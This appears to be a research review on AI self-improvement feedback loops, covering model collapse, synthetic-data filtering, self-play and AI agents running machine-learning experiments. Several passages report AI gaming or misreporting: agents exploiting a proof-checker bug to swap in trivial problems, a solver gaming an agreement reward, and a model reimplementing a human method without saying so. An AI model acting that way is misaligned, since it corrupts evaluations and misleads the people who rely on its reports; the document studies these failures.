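**Self-play in Go.** AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. Its feedback was grounded rather than self-referential because the rules of Go determined who won, even though the program produced all of its own training games. AlphaZero also used a neural network to estimate who was ahead, and training corrected those estimates against the results of finished games. A system can therefore generate all its own data and still get grounded feedback. However, a program that only plays itself may still never meet some strategy that would beat it.

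A proof checker provides grounded feedback only if the agents cannot interfere with it. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. Even a checker with no bugs only confirms that a proof matches its formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

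**Loss on held-out human text** is grounded as long as the text stays out of the training data, because people wrote the text beforehand and the model cannot change it. The loss covers only what people had written by then, and it has the weakness that Schaul describes.

Whether a benchmark written by AI gives grounded feedback depends on where the answers come from. If a model writes integration problems, a program can check each proposed solution numerically, so the score is grounded. If the model also writes the answer key from memory, answers that repeat its mistakes will be marked correct. Even with numerical checks, the model chooses the questions and could leave out whole areas where it is weak. Companies still have good reason to try such benchmarks, because models are exhausting the existing ones faster and faster.

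A judge from another company doesn't fit either definition neatly, because it isn't a copy of the system but may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. When one of these judges was confidently wrong, language models repeated nearly all of its errors. The study could not determine the cause, and disagreements among human raters may explain some of the overlap.

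How much a second judge helps depends on how much its errors overlap with the first judge's. Suppose each judge misses 10% of flaws. If their errors are fully independent, 1% of flaws get past both. If they make exactly the same errors, 10% still do. To find out where a real pair falls between these figures, a company needs some answers that neither judge supplied.

Any fixed evaluator eventually stops being able to detect further improvements, so a long-running loop needs harder tests. Chen and colleagues count at least five separate lines of work in 2026 in which the evaluator improves alongside the system. They consider it an open question whether this avoids self-referential feedback or just moves it up a level. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this as the main missing step. A system would have to make its tests stricter without gaining control over the result, and there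 is little public evidence that any system can.

### Can a closed system keep improving?

Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks how far an AI system could improve with no contact with the outside world. In this setup, an observer outside the closed system judges an agent inside it but cannot send that judgment back in. The agent has to learn from a stand-in, such as a reward function. Schaul argues that it could master any desired capability under three conditions:

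- **Feedback.** The stand-in must be informative enough to learn from, and must stay in line with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage.** The agent's experience must stay broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale.** The system must have enough memory and computing power.

Feedback is especially difficult to get right because learning can correct the agent's behavior but not the feedback. If the reward function is wrong, further training makes the agent better at the wrong thing. Even with good feedback, the agent must explore widely enough to find good solutions, because an evaluator can only reward the solutions the agent finds.

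Schaul illustrates the idea with a system whose observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2024. The system contains an agent, a proof checker and a list of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement on the list. It can also write and store lemmas, which are smaller results that help prove larger ones. Over time it might build up enough lemmas to prove the hypothesis without new data from outside.

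Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem. For other subjects, Schaul proposes that agents play many "language games", each with its own rules and scoring. It is easier to design a reliable score for a narrow game than for intelligence in general. But something still has to judge which games are worth playing, and that judgment must also stay aligned with the intended goal. Schaul concludes that open-ended improvement is possible in principle, although none of the training methods of the time gave sufficient feedback.

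Zenil (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, is much more pessimistic. The core of the argument has four steps:

1. Each new model trains on a mixture. A share α of the data comes from the outside world, and the previous model produces the rest.
2. A truly autonomous system must eventually rely on its own output, so α falls toward zero.
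3. Each round of training adds some random error.
4. Outside data pulls the model back toward the truth. As α approaches zero, this pull disappears and the errors accumulate.

For the average of some quantity that the model has learned, the argument gives:

next error = (1 − α) × current error + new random error

Suppose the new errors in each round are independent and equally large on average. If 10% of the data comes from outside, the accumulated error levels off at about 2.3 times the typical error from one round. If only 1% does, it levels off at about 7 times. With no outside data, it keeps growing, reaching about 10 times after 100 rounds and 100 times after 10,000. Zenil argues that variety also shrinks, a process known as model collapse.

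The second step is the easiest to challenge. Chen and colleagues accept that fully closed loops degrade, but reply that no practical system needs to be fully closed. Even 1% outside data keeps the error bounded in this equation, though nobody has established how much real systems need. The argument also depends on the third step, because if each round used much more data than the last, the new errors might shrink fast enough for their total to stay bounded.

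Zenil exempts systems like AlphaZero, where a program can always determine the right result, but maintains that open-ended subjects have no such verifier. A learned judge would drift in the same way as the model, and a simple fixed metric would stop being a good measure once the model optimized for it (Goodhart's law). Using a group of different models would not solve the problem if they learned only from one another, because their shared errors would remain.

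But the exception covers a lot of AI research, since a computer can measure how fast code runs and check whether it passes its tests. A later version of the paper notes that frontier developers now combine neural networks with symbolic computation, in models including Fable and Astra. It therefore no longer treats these models as purely statistical language models, and describes them as better, though still limited, candidates for this kind of learning.

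Schaul and Zenil agree more than their conclusions suggest. Schaul shows what would follow if a closed system had good feedback, and Zenil doubts that such feedback exists outside formal settings. They mainly disagree about how much of the work of improving AI can be reliably evaluated.

### A closed data center

A hypothetical data center still has electricity but gets no new human data, chips or users. It keeps its AI models, its software and a copy of all the text its owners have collected. Agents continue the research without people.

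Code search would probably keep working well. The agents would still have grounded feedback, because a program's running time is measured on physical chips. Progress would slow once they had found most of the speed-ups within their reach.

Automated experiments could also continue, because the agents could still measure loss on held-out text. However, the agents would have to share a fixed number of chips and would have a limited stock of human text. After thousands of experiments on the same sample of that text, some of the winning changes would lower loss only on that sample.

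Synthetic data would keep helping in some subjects but not in others. Models could keep writing and solving programming problems, using tests to check the solutions. But to learn to give better advice, they would have to rely on judgments collected from earlier users. As the models changed, those judgments would apply to less and less of what they wrote.

Agents could still design chips and test them in simulation, but no factory would make them, so the hardware loop would stop. The revenue loop would end immediately because there would be no customers. Research that depends on the physical world would suffer too. As Genewein and colleagues point out, an AI system might propose new physical laws very quickly, but confirming them takes real experiments, and using an AI researcher doesn't make chemical reactions run faster.

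A software-only intelligence explosion assumes only that the stock of chips is fixed. People could still supply outside signals by providing fresh data, noticing when a score had become misleading and choosing new problems. Arguments that a fully closed system must degrade therefore don't rule out such an explosion.

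## Training on data that AI systems generate

An AI company that wants more training data than people have written can have its models write some. In this loop, a model generates text, a filter discards part of it, and a new model trains on the rest and then generates the next batch. The results depend heavily on what does the filtering and on whether the company keeps its human-written data.

### Four ways to generate the data

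Rephrasing is the method closest to ordinary pretraining. A model rewrites a web page as, say, a textbook passage or a set of questions and answers, so the facts still come from a human source. According to research reviewed in *It's All Training* (2026), models memorize rewritten pages better than pages repeated word for word, and many recent models use some form of rephrasing. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) released 486 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of rephrased web text. The paper mixes this text with original web text so that no model trains only on AI output.

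STaR keeps solutions only if they end in the right answer, so people need to supply only problems and an answer key. But it also keeps solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues describe a later system, ReST-MCTS*, which scores the intermediate steps to catch these solutions.

Self-rewarding models train without reference answers. The model writes responses, judges them, and trains on its own judgments. Training therefore changes how it judges as well as how it writes. If its judgment improves, it can select better data for the next round, but no external test checks whether its judgment has improved.

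Some systems also invent the tasks. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, a proposer writes problems, a solver tries to answer them, and both learn from the results. Absolute Zero's problems are small programs, so running the code gives the correct answer. R-Zero's are mathematics questions, and according to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the system rewards the proposer for questions that leave the solver uncertain and penalizes repetition. Neither system uses human-written tasks, although both start from a model pretrained on human text.

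### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a model trains on 100 documents, one of which is about beekeeping, and learns the proportions perfectly. When it writes 100 new documents, each has a 1% chance of being about beekeeping. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on the new documents will never write about beekeeping.

A topic that survives the first generation can still disappear later. The chance that it is gone rises to about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Common topics are much less likely to disappear. If ten of the original documents were about cooking, the first new batch would leave cooking out only about once in 38,000 tries.

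This is the simplest form of model collapse, and a limited sample is enough to cause it even if each model learns without error. Real models also make learning errors, which later models can inherit. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output has little resemblance to the original data and often much less variety.

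They tested this on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote continuations of the passages in that set, and these formed an artificial dataset of the same size for training the next model. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. When later generations trained on none of the original data, perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, it got only slightly worse. The later models produced more and more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would never have produced.

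This paper made model collapse famous, but its main experiment was an unusually harsh test. The model was tiny, and the researchers generated text with beam search, which favors likely continuations and so tends to drop unusual ones. Most importantly, they discarded the previous data at each generation, which AI companies don't have to do.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training on generated data. The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version, the new stories replaced the previous data. In the other, the researchers added them to all the data they already had, then trained a fresh model on the total.

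When each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the loss on held-out stories rose from generation to generation at every model size, but when the new data was added to the earlier data, the loss stayed the same or fell. By the tenth generation of replacement, the smallest model wrote sentences such as "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." Because accumulation also made the datasets larger, the researchers tested replacement with synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

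The team could calculate the difference for linear models, a much simpler kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table takes the error after training once on real data as 1:

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with ever-larger synthetic sets | Add to all earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.63 |

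When each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, every generation adds as much error as the first. If the data accumulates instead, generation *i* adds at most 1/*i*² as much error as the first, because its new data is a shrinking share of the total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total added error stays within about 1.64 times what the first generation adds. This bound holds even though the real data's share of the total falls toward zero. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear models.

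In the beekeeping example, the one real document would stay in the training set forever. The topic could become rarer but never vanish.

Accumulation worked better for some models than for others. The error stayed roughly flat over eight generations for a model that generates molecular structures. It still rose for a model that generates faces, although much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared. OpenAI models wrote TinyStories, which makes it an odd choice of "real" data. The TinyStories experiment therefore shows that keeping the original data prevents decline relative to that data, but does not test whether models match the variety of human writing.

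### What later work has settled

Theory and experiments both indicate that a series of models gets worse when each model is trained only on the output of the one before it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), larger batches do not solve the problem, but keeping even 1% real data changes how the system behaves.

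Findings on mixing real and synthetic data conflict less than they seem to. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks to zero. But that analysis held the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaced a real one. The resulting model had higher error than one trained on real data alone, which the paper counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that keeps growing from one generation to the next. Both results can be true, since replacing real data with synthetic data can make a company's models worse without making each generation worse than the last.

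In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The original researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

Schaeffer (who worked on both papers) and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely because AI companies keep their real data and improve their filters. They also calculated how long total collapse would take in a model like the beekeeping example. The expected number of generations is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its variety, so with as much text as the internet holds, people could train trillions of models first. But rare cases can disappear much sooner, and the researchers expect some to, though nobody knows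 how many or how fast.

A company could easily miss this kind of forgetting, because average loss on held-out text barely changes when a model forgets something that appears once in a million documents. In an AI research feedback loop, the forgotten cases might include unusual methods that later turn out to matter.

### What a filter adds

Keeping real data in the training set can stop a decline, but the loop makes progress only if the new data contains information the generator lacked, which a filter can supply.

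Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 30% of its attempts. A new model trained on all of these attempts learns to solve it about 30% of the time. If a checker first removes every wrong answer, the new model trains only on correct answers, which the old model produced but could not distinguish from its mistakes.

Each verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries the full bit if the model succeeds half the time, about 0.88 bits if it succeeds 30% of the time, and only 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time. This is one reason to train on problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

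The checker does not have to be perfect. If it accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, then 79% of the accepted answers in this example are right. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) shows the same effect with small models trained on arithmetic. Without a filter, a new model did worse than the one that generated its data, even when it trained on 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had. The researchers then varied the quality of the filter from 0.5 (random selection) to 1 (perfect selection), and with 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator at about 0.6.

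In some settings, training on selected synthetic data can work better than training on human data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic examples gave better results than the full human-written dataset.

A model can learn only a limited amount from any one filter on AI-generated data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that filtering by an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, can bring early improvements, but that over many rounds the model moves toward the verifier's estimate. For example, if the true value is 5.0, the verifier's estimate is 5.2 and the model starts at 6.0, the model improves until it reaches about 5.2 and stays there. In an experiment with handwritten digits, filtered training still produced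 clear images after 40 rounds, while unfiltered training produced badly degraded ones.

Filtering also doesn't guarantee stable training. In the mathematics experiments of *Spend Wisely* (2025), models that trained on the same amount of filtered data each round improved at first and then got worse. Increasing the amount each round gave steadier gains. Chen and colleagues describe a code-writing study in which the reward was a genuine pass-or-fail test. Even so, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero. A correct verifier keeps false successes out of the data, but training can fail in other ways.

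### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A filter can make the data worse if its errors match the generator's. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, confidently gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, and makes various other mistakes the remaining 20%. A copy of the model then judges the answers. Because it shares the misconception, it accepts 90% of the confident wrong answers, but only 50% of the correct answers and 10% of the other mistakes. The share of correct answers falls from 30% before filtering to about 24% after.

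Of the answers that pass, about 73% contain the confident mistake and 24% are correct. The filter has removed most of the slips, so the data looks cleaner and more consistent. But the next model and the next judge will both be more likely to make the same mistake.

A 2025 study of self-rewarding reinforcement learning found that rewards tied to confidence were consistently too high for confident mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite it as an example of what they call the self-confirming loop.

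### Self-play and the choice of tasks

When a model generates its own training tasks, a bad task can be as harmful as a bad grade. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied the two effects separately using Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote short Python programs and predicted what each would print.

The researchers varied the gate that decided which programs entered the training set and the reward given to the solver. The gate either required a program to run successfully and print the same result twice, or was turned off, which let in almost anything. The reward depended either on the program's real output or on how well the model's 16 answers agreed with one another. The researchers then repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial programming language in which every valid program has exactly one result.

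| Gate | What the solver's reward depends on | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | Real output | Below 0.01 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Below 0.01 | 0.18–0.38 |

Without the gate, the solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps in Python, its reward was near the maximum and its accuracy near zero. Rewarding it for matching the real output did not help in Python, because the proposer began writing programs whose results varied from run to run. Programs in the artificial language could not vary this way, and accuracy stayed near its starting point.

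Surprisingly, when Pu and colleagues also scored the proposer against real outputs, the ungated solver that was rewarded for agreement collapsed faster. They explain that this proposer wrote cleaner problems, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a single wrong answer.

Even when the gate let in only 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, though accuracy on test problems hardly changed. As that share rose from 20% to 40%, accuracy on test problems of the same kind fell from 0.651 to 0.004. A broader average of several tests still looked normal at that point, so a company watching only the average would have missed the drop.

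Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of data affects stability more than the reward does. This is convincing for their setup, but the gate provides grounded feedback by running each program, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can safely grade itself without an outside check. The runs also lasted at most 700 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable setup took longer than that to collapse.

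Even with the gate, the proposer ran out of useful tasks. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by practicing on stored problems, and stopped improving after about step 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new programs were entering the training set. Letting in faulty programs to increase variety made the results worse.

Chen and colleagues report the same narrowing, with proposers tending to settle on the few kinds of problem that earn a reward. A penalty for repetition may not prevent this. R-Zero's penalty compares the wording of questions, so it can miss problems that are worded differently but require the same skill. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion" and compares the skills instead.

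*Tool-R0* (2026) notes that a generator given only general instructions to be diverse keeps producing a few likely patterns. Tool-R0 therefore chooses the subject and number of steps at random and states them in each request. *Learning What to Practice* describes systems that go further by drawing on outside material. SPICE writes its questions from documents, and R-Few uses human-labeled examples. Both give up some independence from human data to get a wider range of tasks.

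### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes models better at solving problems on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities or brings out ones that pretraining had already produced.

If a pretrained model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raised its success rate to 50% would greatly improve its chance of solving the problem in one attempt, but would raise its chance over 256 attempts only from 92% to nearly 100%. If the model never solves the problem, however, a pass-or-fail reward gives it nothing to learn from.

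Several findings suggest that much of the gain comes from abilities the model already has. Chen and colleagues cite LaTRO, a method that improved reasoning by using the model's own probabilities instead of an outside reward. Its developers described this as unlocking reasoning that was already there. He and colleagues found that rewarding confidence usually strengthened the answer a model already preferred. But neither method used a checker, so these results provide little evidence about what a model can learn with one. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that learning from examples has a limit, since a model can carry out some procedures that it cannot learn from written traces of the reasoning.

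AlphaZero learned Go from its own games, which is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new skills as well as bring out existing ones. Language models search a much larger space, where random attempts at a hard problem are unlikely to succeed. They may need to learn from easier problems first, which a good proposer would provide.

Greater reliability can also look much like a new ability. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task only 12% of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time. The model can then generate successful examples of long tasks that it rarely finished before, and its successor can train on them. The loop may therefore make progress even if each round of training only sharpens skills the model already has.

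It is less clear how far these gains spread. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, models that practiced predicting a program's output also got better at working out its input and at writing code. But these tasks are closely related, and a computer can check all three.

For tasks with no checker, the evidence is mostly indirect. In one benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, 12 frontier models judged 1,099 research proposals, consistently too favorably when compared with human reviewers' scores. Strong performance on checkable tasks has therefore not automatically produced sound research judgment. The benchmark did not compare the same models before and after the training, so it does not show how much the training helped. Researchers can train a model with another AI system as the judge, but that brings back the problem of shared mistakes.

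### Is data a bottleneck in 2026?

Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quadrillion tokens of text are available, about 67 times what Llama 3 used. Two more tenfold increases would exceed that total, and much of the text is probably not worth training on. *It's All Training* cites an experiment in which mixing one part useful text with seven parts junk cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20.

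Cunningham and colleagues list data as one possible bottleneck on AI progress. They also cite the opposing view that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so a fixed supply would keep becoming more useful.

Synthetic data can greatly extend the supply of training text. *It's All Training*, a paper mostly from the French company Pleias, turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few other sources into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning, and trained a model with about 600 million parameters on this text alone. The model scored 0.7 points below Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size, on open-ended tasks and 4.7 points below it on multiple-choice tasks, despite training on a small fraction as many tokens. It also beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs by at least 11 points, even after those models received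 extra training in following instructions.

This doesn't show that 58,698 articles are enough to train a good language model, because the systems that wrote the synthetic text, including a frontier model that supplied examples, had already learned from much larger collections of human writing. The new model was weaker on tests that reward broad knowledge, as expected from its limited sources. Yang's Stanford thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), is more relevant to feedback loops. In it, a model generated extra pretraining data from a fixed collection of human writing, without learning from a stronger model, and this improved its basic abilities. Nobody has shown publicly how many times a frontier company could repeat that.

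A general shortage of text therefore does not appear to be stopping frontier models from improving in 2026, although companies do not publish enough about their training data to be sure. Some kinds of data are probably much scarcer. Models can help produce reinforcement learning tasks for programming and mathematics, but good examples of choosing which research project to pursue are harder to generate, because a project's result may take months to appear and the reason for it may be unclear.

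### How little outside signal is enough?

The experiments so far measure outside signal in different ways, so they do not establish a single minimum. Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text and saw only slight damage, but they tested a very small model over nine generations. In the linear models of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the share of real data could fall toward zero without causing collapse, as long as no real data was discarded. For arithmetic, a filter only somewhat better than chance was enough for a new model to outperform the one that generated its training data.

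Self-play seems less tolerant of errors than training on a fixed set of tasks. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained on fixed tasks kept most of its gains with a verifier error rate of up to 15%. In their own self-play experiment, admitting 5% of the faulty tasks was enough to make the solver's reward diverge from the truth. They suggest that faulty tasks also change what the proposer writes next, so errors lead to more errors.

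Chen and colleagues conclude that no one has established the "exchange rate" between outside signal and continued improvement. Zenil's argument does not give the minimum outside signal that real systems need. To find that minimum, researchers would have to run the loop for many generations with a large model, separately varying the amount of outside checking, the number of new human examples and the range of tasks. The minimum would probably differ between programming, where running a test takes little effort, and subjects where only an expert can recognize a mistake.

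## AI agents that run machine-learning experiments

An AI agent can now take a machine-learning experiment from first idea to final score without help. Running the experiment shows whether the code works and how well the trained model performs. But the agent also has to decide what to test and what each result means, and it has much less evidence to check those decisions against.

### One full cycle

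*EvoMaster* (2026) documents one small project. The agent had to train Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that had only been pretrained, to do better on GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question.

The agent read the task and the official scoring program, then formed a hypothesis about which data and training settings would help. It found multiple-choice questions from outside GPQA and used them to train a model, which scored zero when tested on 20 GPQA questions.

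A score of zero could mean bad data, too little training or answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. The agent saw from the model's output that it was copying the prompt's instructions instead of answering. It changed the format of the training examples, trained again and selected a saved version of the model, which scored 30.1% on the full test, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The agent had completed every step of the cycle, but the model was only a little better than guessing, which would score about 25%.

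| Step | What the agent gets back | Grounded or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a hypothesis | Nothing until the experiment ends | Judgment |
| Write the code | Error messages and test results | Grounded, though code that runs may not do what the hypothesis requires |
| Train the model | Loss, accuracy, running time | Grounded |
| Read the result | A score | The score is grounded, but explaining it takes judgment |
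| Choose the next test | Nothing until the next experiment ends | Judgment |

AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

### From writing papers to improving a score

The AI Scientist, introduced by Sakana AI in 2024, was an early attempt to automate the whole research cycle. It generated ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and drafted a paper about them. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports that it became the first system to produce a manuscript that passed peer review. In February 2026, a later system called FARS completed 100 papers in 228 hours with no human intervention, at an average cost of $1,040 each.

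Audits of The AI Scientist's output found inflated claims, contradictory metrics and results that nobody could reproduce from the reported code. But a feedback loop can work without papers if it produces changes that make the next model better, and several newer systems skip the paper and try to improve a score directly.

Karpathy's *autoresearch* is the simplest of these. Only three files matter (Karpathy, 2026). The agent can edit the first, which contains the model and its training loop. It must not edit the second, which prepares the data and calculates the score. A person writes the third, which contains the agent's instructions. Every training run lasts five minutes, so the agent can run about 100 experiments a night.

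*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a two-day session in which the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This second test matters because a search through 700 candidates is bound to turn up some that only look good on the model used for the search. But the larger model was still small, and the agent had only 630 lines of code to work with.

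Critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good training settings and architectures. He replied that those methods were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments as a language model can. achierius and Karpathy (2026) discussed examples on the forum Hacker News. In a second session, the agent cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level from 1.8 to 1.65 hours, partly by writing new architecture code that tuning settings would not have produced. But Karpathy had told the agent to look for inspiration in a public project where people collect such speed-ups, so at least some of the ideas probably came from that project.

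### Learning from the results of experiments

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) tests whether models come up with better ideas when they can see how earlier ones turned out. Earlier studies had found that ideas from language models often convinced experts who read them but proved ineffective when people tried them.

In this system, a model describes an idea in plain English. A coding model then writes ten versions of the necessary code change in parallel and revises any that fail to apply to the existing program. The first version that applies successfully runs on a cluster of chips, and the system returns its score to the first model.

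The first round contained only new ideas. In the second, half the ideas were variants of earlier ones that had beaten the starting method, and the other half were new. Later rounds shifted toward variants. After ten rounds, the best results were as follows:

| Task | Starting method | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems | 48.0% correct | 69.4% | 68.8% |
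| Train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results for the first task came from students in a Stanford course, and those for the second came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest METR also used. People had been improving the contest code for a long time, and the search fell far short of their results. On the mathematics task, the winning idea was to remove two components of the standard reinforcement learning method and then tune the settings carefully. Its lead of 0.6 points is small, especially since the researchers picked the best of about 500 ideas using the same problems they used for the reported score.

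The models learned from the results. With the same number of ideas, the search clearly beat asking for independent ideas and keeping the best. But the ideas from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ones as the search went on.

Si and colleagues also used the experiments' scores as a reward to train a 30-billion-parameter model to propose better ideas. In the mathematics task, the average score of its ideas rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best score in each round showed no clear improvement. In the other task, the model converged on two easy changes, which made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 near the end. More complicated ideas often failed to run and received no reward, so the model learned to avoid them.

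The reward was fully grounded, but it favored a high average, while research depends on the best result. Suppose a safe idea always gives a gain of 1, while a risky idea gives a gain of 10 but works only 1% of the time. The safe idea has ten times the average gain, but a researcher who tries 128 different risky ideas has a 72% chance that at least one works.

### Post-training a larger model

Most public experiments of this kind use very small models, but *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model for a public logic-puzzle contest.

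People first wrote and checked a working training program. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents received a copy. One reran the program unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven tried different changes. Another agent then summarized the results, and a "meta agent" used the summary to rewrite the search instructions for the next round. Every round started from the original program rather than the previous winner's code, so the team could compare results across rounds. An earlier version, in which specialized agents passed unfinished work to one another, failed because unnoticed differences built up along with the intended changes.

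| Round | Internal development score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The top human entry scored 0.87. The development and leaderboard scores diverged in the third round, mainly because agents improved the model's results on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. When agents gave those puzzles less weight, the model got worse at them but kept its place on the leaderboard. The meta agent therefore told the next agents to look for changes that might lower the development score but raise the leaderboard score.

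Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system stopped relying on its own measure of success. But people had already told the meta agent, in instructions it could not edit, that the leaderboard was authoritative and that a gap between the two scores was a warning. The agents worked out what caused the gap and what to do about it, but they didn't have to work out which score to believe.

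The system also read the public leaderboard after every round and used it to choose its next steps, so 0.86 may partly reflect a good fit to that leaderboard. Human contestants could do the same, so comparing the score with 0.87 is fairer than judging it alone. The result comes from a single campaign. Shi and colleagues have also run the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but without human results for comparison, those runs show only that it works at those sizes.

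### How well agents do research in late 2026

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents could finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents passed 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Their failure rate on the coding tasks is a reason to doubt that engineering is always the easy part.

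Agents do worse when they have to manage a longer project. In PostTrainBench, they post-train small models. Four such models average 29% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, when post-trained by their own developers. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that the versions trained by GPT-5.4 agents averaged between 0% and 3.3%, where 3.3% is one correct answer. This test was unusually hard for models of that size. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects PostTrainBench scores to become misleading as they rise, because most of the difficulty in post-training is in gaining the last few percentage points without damaging the model's other abilities.

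Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can match a discovery that people have already made but the agents have not seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new post-training method. They compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. GPT-5.6 Sol's method also seems to have come from older work.

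Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing the paper's method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to reimplement it but gave up. Neither matched the original result. The agents therefore had trouble both coming up with the idea and making it work once it was known. InnovationEval has so far used only one human discovery. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

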